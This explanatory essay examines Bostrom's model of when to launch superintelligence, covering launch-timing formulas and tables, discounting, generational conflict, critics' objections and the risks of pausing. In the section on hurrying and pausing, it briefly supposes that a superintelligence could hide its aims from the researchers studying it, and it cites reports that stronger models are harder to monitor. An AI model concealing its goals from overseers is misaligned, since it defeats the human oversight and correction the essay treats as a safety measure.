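Few people want to launch superintelligence today or ban it forever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year. He uses m0 for the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5%, and m1 for the yearly chance afterwards, which is 1/1,400 or 0.07%. If p is the current catastrophe probability, waiting pays for as long as p falls each year by more than:

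m0(1 − p) − m1

Someone who dies during a year of waiting misses the benefits of a launch, but only if the launch would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − p. The year spent waiting is also a year of life, which offsets a small part of this loss. If p is 20%, the net loss is 2.5% × 0.8 − 0.07%, so waiting is worthwhile if another year of research lowers the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points.

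The appendix to Bostrom's paper gives the best launch date directly. He assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If p₀ is the risk today and r is the rate at which it shrinks, the best time to wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk a year, r is 0.105. A risk of 20% would at first fall by 2.1 percentage points a year, slightly faster than the required 1.9, so the formula gives a wait of eight months. The table shows some of his other results.

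| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in the top right corner, apparently by mistake, since his formula gives 31.4. The wait is longest when the danger is high and research is slow but still useful, because fast research makes a long wait unnecessary and people gain little by waiting for research that achieves almost nothing.

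The same formula gives the risk that would remain at the best time to launch. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, however high it was at the start. If research removes 50% each year, the risk at launch would be 3.4%. If it removes only 1%, the risk would be 69%, so the launch would probably kill everyone.

These results probably exaggerate the harm of a short delay. A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives an average of 40 more years, but real people face a low risk for decades and a high one in old age. Only about 0.77% of the world's people die each year. If the rule uses that figure, waiting is worthwhile at a 20% catastrophe probability when the risk falls by about 0.5 percentage points a year, instead of 1.9. If research removed 5% of the remaining risk each year, or one point in the first year, launching at once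 would be best under Bostrom's death rate. Under the actual rate, which will rise slowly as today's population ages, waiting for most of a decade would be best.

### Discounting, quality of life and fear of risk

Many people care less about the distant future than about next year. Economists allow for this by discounting, or counting each year of life a little less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth only about as much as 33 years today, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%. When the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of it a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

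Better lives afterward, by contrast, favor an earlier launch. If they were twice as good, the best choice in that case would again be to launch immediately, even with discounting. But the effect levels off, and Bostrom finds that making life a thousand or ten thousand times better would change little, because people would still need to survive the launch to enjoy it.

People may also value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. When he combines this caution, based on estimates from health economics, with the discounting and the better lives, the best wait is 1.1 years if the risk starts at 20% and 8.4 years if it starts at 50%. The risk at launch is still high, at 17.9% in the first case and 20.6% in the second.

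### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet released it, because researchers could then study the system itself and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, research removes risk at 70% a year for the first three and a half months and 25% a year for the next year. The rate then falls to 5% or 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that.

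If such a system existed today with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the best choice would be to pause for 1.3 years, by which time the risk would be about 10.5%. About 83 million people would die of all causes during the pause, but expected deaths from a catastrophe would fall by almost 800 million.

In these scenarios, researchers would make slower progress before the system is finished, so Bostrom often finds it best to build it sooner and pause afterwards, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would normally take five years to build and the risk started at 20%, the best plan would be to build it at once if that were possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

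He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous their system is. In this version, the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth. A system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe passes four tests out of five, so the tests mainly catch the most dangerous systems. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk slightly. Bostrom adds that tests only help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

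The advice to hurry depends on the burst of progress expected once researchers can study the finished system. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that stronger models are becoming harder to monitor, which is some reason to expect a smaller burst. If a superintelligence could hide its aims from the researchers studying it, they would learn little from having it early and would do better to spend more time on weaker systems they understand.

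Pausing is also dangerous when a laboratory already has a powerful system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that can pause to do more safety research but remains exposed to risk from its existing systems. A month's delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from later development by more than the risk the laboratory faces during that month. Growing computing power complicates the comparison, because a laboratory that pauses has more of it when it resumes and could then develop faster.

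### If cures come slowly or ageing proves stubborn

Superintelligence would not extend lifespans to 1,400 years on the day it launched, and its treatments might not stop ageing at all. The next table therefore repeats the now-or-never calculation with less generous assumptions.

| What a successful launch brings | Average years left | Launching beats never launching if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
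| 1,400 years for everyone, at once | 1,400 | 97% |
| The same, but 20 years after the launch | 865 | 95% |
| 1,400 years for one person in five, nothing for the rest | 312 | 87% |
| A one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years for everyone, otherwise 60 | 194 | 79% |
| 20 more years | 60 | 33% |
| 10 more years | 50 | 20% |
| 3 more years | 43 | 7% |

Slow trials hardly change the answer, because even a 20-year wait is short compared with 1,400 years. Whether medicine can stop ageing matters far more. Curing every cancer would add about three years to life expectancy in a rich country, which would justify a risk of at most 7%. The median forecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected rapid AI progress to add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100, compared with slow progress. A ten-year gain would justify a risk of up to 20%.

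The best launch date also depends on how much longer people would live if superintelligence succeeded. If they gained only 20 years and the risk were 20%, waiting would be better whenever research lowered the risk by more than a third of a percentage point a year, instead of 1.9 points.

Even a small chance of stopping ageing has a large effect on the result. A one-in-a-hundred chance of living 1,400 years, with 60 years otherwise, would raise the limit from 33% to 45%. The high figures depend mostly on treatments that nobody has shown to work in people. They also don't reflect who benefits. In the third row, four people in five would bear the full risk of extinction and gain nothing, so no risk would be worthwhile for them. This could happen, since hepatitis C pills have reached only 20% of the people eligible for treatment.

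### Old people and young people

Averages also hide a conflict between generations. The table applies Bostrom's rule to Americans of different ages, using their actual 2024 death rates and a 20% probability of catastrophe.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Yearly fall in risk that makes waiting worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | None needed |
| 50 | 0.39% | 0.2 points |
| 60 | 0.88% | 0.6 points |
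| 70 | 1.8% | 1.4 points |
| 80 | 4.6% | 3.6 points |
| 90 | 13.8% | 11 points |

A healthy 20-year-old already has the low risk of death that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so they lose almost nothing by waiting. A 90-year-old probably wouldn't survive a long delay. Bostrom's main calculation uses a 2.5% annual risk of death, which is the risk for an American in their early seventies.

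Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor have more reason to want an early launch. He thinks governments that give extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer earlier dates than his main results suggest. This argument holds for old and sick people everywhere, but it is weaker for poor people, because they tend to get new medicines last and many die of illnesses that existing medicine could treat.

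One reason to favour the young is the view that about seventy years make a full life and extra years after that matter little, which would lead to much longer waits for superintelligence. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people undervalue old age only when it brings illness and loneliness, as it does now. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Concern for family could favour either waiting or hurrying, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents.

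### Future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He estimated that if people settled other galaxies, each second of delay would prevent an enormous number of possible lives. But because the galaxies will last for billions of years, extinction would prevent vastly more lives than delay would. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He also noted that people who care only about those now alive have more reason to hurry.

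On the impersonal view, ordinary deaths hardly affect when to launch, because new people replace those who die. The main reason not to wait is the chance that some other disaster wipes out humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares that background risk with the risk of the launch. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would raise the chance of success by no more, proportionally, than the background risk would lower it. If other disasters have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and the launch risk is 20%, waiting another year is worthwhile even if research lowers the launch risk by only slightly more than 0.08 percentage points.

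Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that people who care only about their own survival should accept bigger risks, so sharing safety techniques with them might not always make the world safer. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* adds that delay lowers the total risk only if AI is more dangerous than all other threats to humanity combined. If engineered pandemics were the greater threat, a superintelligence that could prevent them would be worth having sooner.

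The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. If people value every doubling of income equally, it is best to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra income falls faster than that, it is best to stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lets them live longer, since a rich person still gains a lot from extra years of life.

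In her 2023 essay *The Costs of Caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper argued, without a formal model, that if AI could do the work of human scientists, slowing it down would also delay life-saving cures.

Most people probably care about both themselves and future generations, and a small concern for the future changes Bostrom's results a great deal. A commenter on LessWrong, the forum where he posted the paper, suggested asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes 10% of it a year, Bostrom's formula implies that they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6.3% instead of 18.6%.

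### Consent and the value of the gamble

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's position abhorrent. He doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He adds that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. Most Americans would probably not agree now, judging by the poll published with the Statement on Superintelligence.

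Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on the forum that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A person-affecting view could count those wishes, because existing people hold them, but Bostrom's calculation leaves them out. Bostrom replied that his paper does discuss people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, and for their parents, which favours hurrying. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside.

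On consent, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but still benefits from a calculation of the risks. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that falls well short of the ideal, so he wants to help the people involved judge which way to push. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but unlike a patient facing surgery, the world's people have no way to refuse the launch of superintelligence.

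Another commenter on the forum imagined an offer to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, the same as it would if superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost anyone would be horrified by the offer. The gamble on superintelligence is worse in one way, because it would probably leave nobody, while the survivors of the random killing could have children and rebuild.

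Bostrom replied that his first calculation shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks that actively killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected numbers are the same. The random killing would also give people very unequal lives. These replies deal with the 97% figure, but the objection still applies to his later models, in which the best time to launch often comes when the risk is near 20%. Most people would still be shocked by a deal that killed one person in five to give the rest very long lives.

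Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. The arithmetic bears this out, since a 3% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, more than a certain 40. Bostrom answered that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct overall. He sees it as one element of a more complicated ethics and thinks this element is worth working out separately. He also pointed out that governments usually give little weight to people who may be born thousands of years from now. Habryka replied that politicians who care less about future people would still be appalled if humanity ended.

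Häggström suspects that Bostrom's careful qualifications let him deny responsibility when others quote his conclusion without them. Bostrom admitted on the forum that people could quote it that way. He writes in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself, but most readers will remember the comparison with surgery better.

Bostrom's model also treats every failure as sudden death. He notes that a superintelligence with bad aims might leave some people alive, which would make the gamble look better. Some of his critics on the forum worry about outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such an outcome were at all likely, a life expectancy calculation would understate the danger, because it would count years of servitude as a gain.

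### Waiting without giving up the cures

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues for a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI. Bostrom answers that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too, of old age and disease. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it, and would like people to build it eventually, once someone knows how to make it safe. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce exceptionally intelligent people who could work that out.

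They disagree with Bostrom more about facts than about values, because they think a launch with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk is 99%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 16 years when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and 35 years when it removes 1%. If research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. Someone who accepted both his ethics and their estimate of the risk would therefore also want a long delay.

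Medicine would keep improving during the delay. A pause might have to cover the powerful AI that Amodei's forecast depends on, which would delay the fastest progress he expects. But researchers could keep using tools like AlphaFold and today's general models. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would make waiting less harmful. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he argues, they might sensibly wait 50 years to launch it, because their risk of dying in that time would be about the same as in less than ten years today. He doubts that such a breakthrough would come quickly, because trials and delivery take so long.

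Governments could use a pause in developing superintelligence to get new treatments to patients faster. Suppose treatments invented by a superintelligence would take ten years to reach most patients, because of slow trials, missing data and weak clinics. If governments paused for three years and used the time to shorten the process to seven, the cures would arrive in the same year as if they had launched it now without reforms. No one would die because of the pause. But if governments made the same reforms without pausing, the cures would arrive three years sooner, so the pause avoids extra deaths from late cures only if governments wouldn't otherwise have made the reforms. Most of the reforms would save lives even if superintelligence never came. In poorer countries alone, good health care could prevent about 8.6 million deaths a year.

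Preserving the brains of people who die is a more speculative way to reduce the number of lives lost to delay. If memories and personality depend on the connections between brain cells, a future technology might restore a person whose brain still has them. In 2018 the company 21st Century Medicine won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections remained visible under an electron microscope. Neuroscientists surveyed by Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues typically estimated about a 40% chance that memories could be recovered from a well-preserved brain. Nobody has revived a preserved person, and companies have frozen only a few hundred people since the 1960s.

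At a 20% probability of catastrophe, waiting would be worthwhile if the risk fell by at least 1.9 percentage points a year. That threshold would drop to 1.1 if doctors preserved everyone who died and 40% of them later returned to life. Critics on the forum complained that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention preservation. He replied that progress on it would be a good reason to wait longer, and that current methods might already work. But he thinks the social obstacles are formidable, because hardly anyone has signed up, and he expects treatments for ageing to be easier to spread.

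### How a pause could go wrong

Nobody can choose a launch date for the whole world. Bostrom lists many ways that trying to delay superintelligence could do harm. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause later, when it would help more. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and software could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast when it ended. The pause might also never end. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they could keep finding reasons to wait while other people died.

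He thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading company uses up some of its lead over its rivals, because the pause ends automatically when they catch up. But he estimates that the lead is only a matter of months, which may be shorter than the pause his models suggest. A government ban could last longer but might stay in place after it is no longer needed. Among international agreements, he prefers a short one in which the United States and China stop their largest training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that the data centres are idle.

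Countries might agree to a pause for selfish reasons. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one slightly ahead, and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure drawn from surveys of experts. If leaders think losing control of AI would be bad enough, each country does better by pausing as long as the other does too. If they fear falling behind more than they fear a catastrophe, both keep racing, even when they expect the race to end in disaster. The country that is behind may be especially tempted to continue, because it could overtake a more cautious rival.
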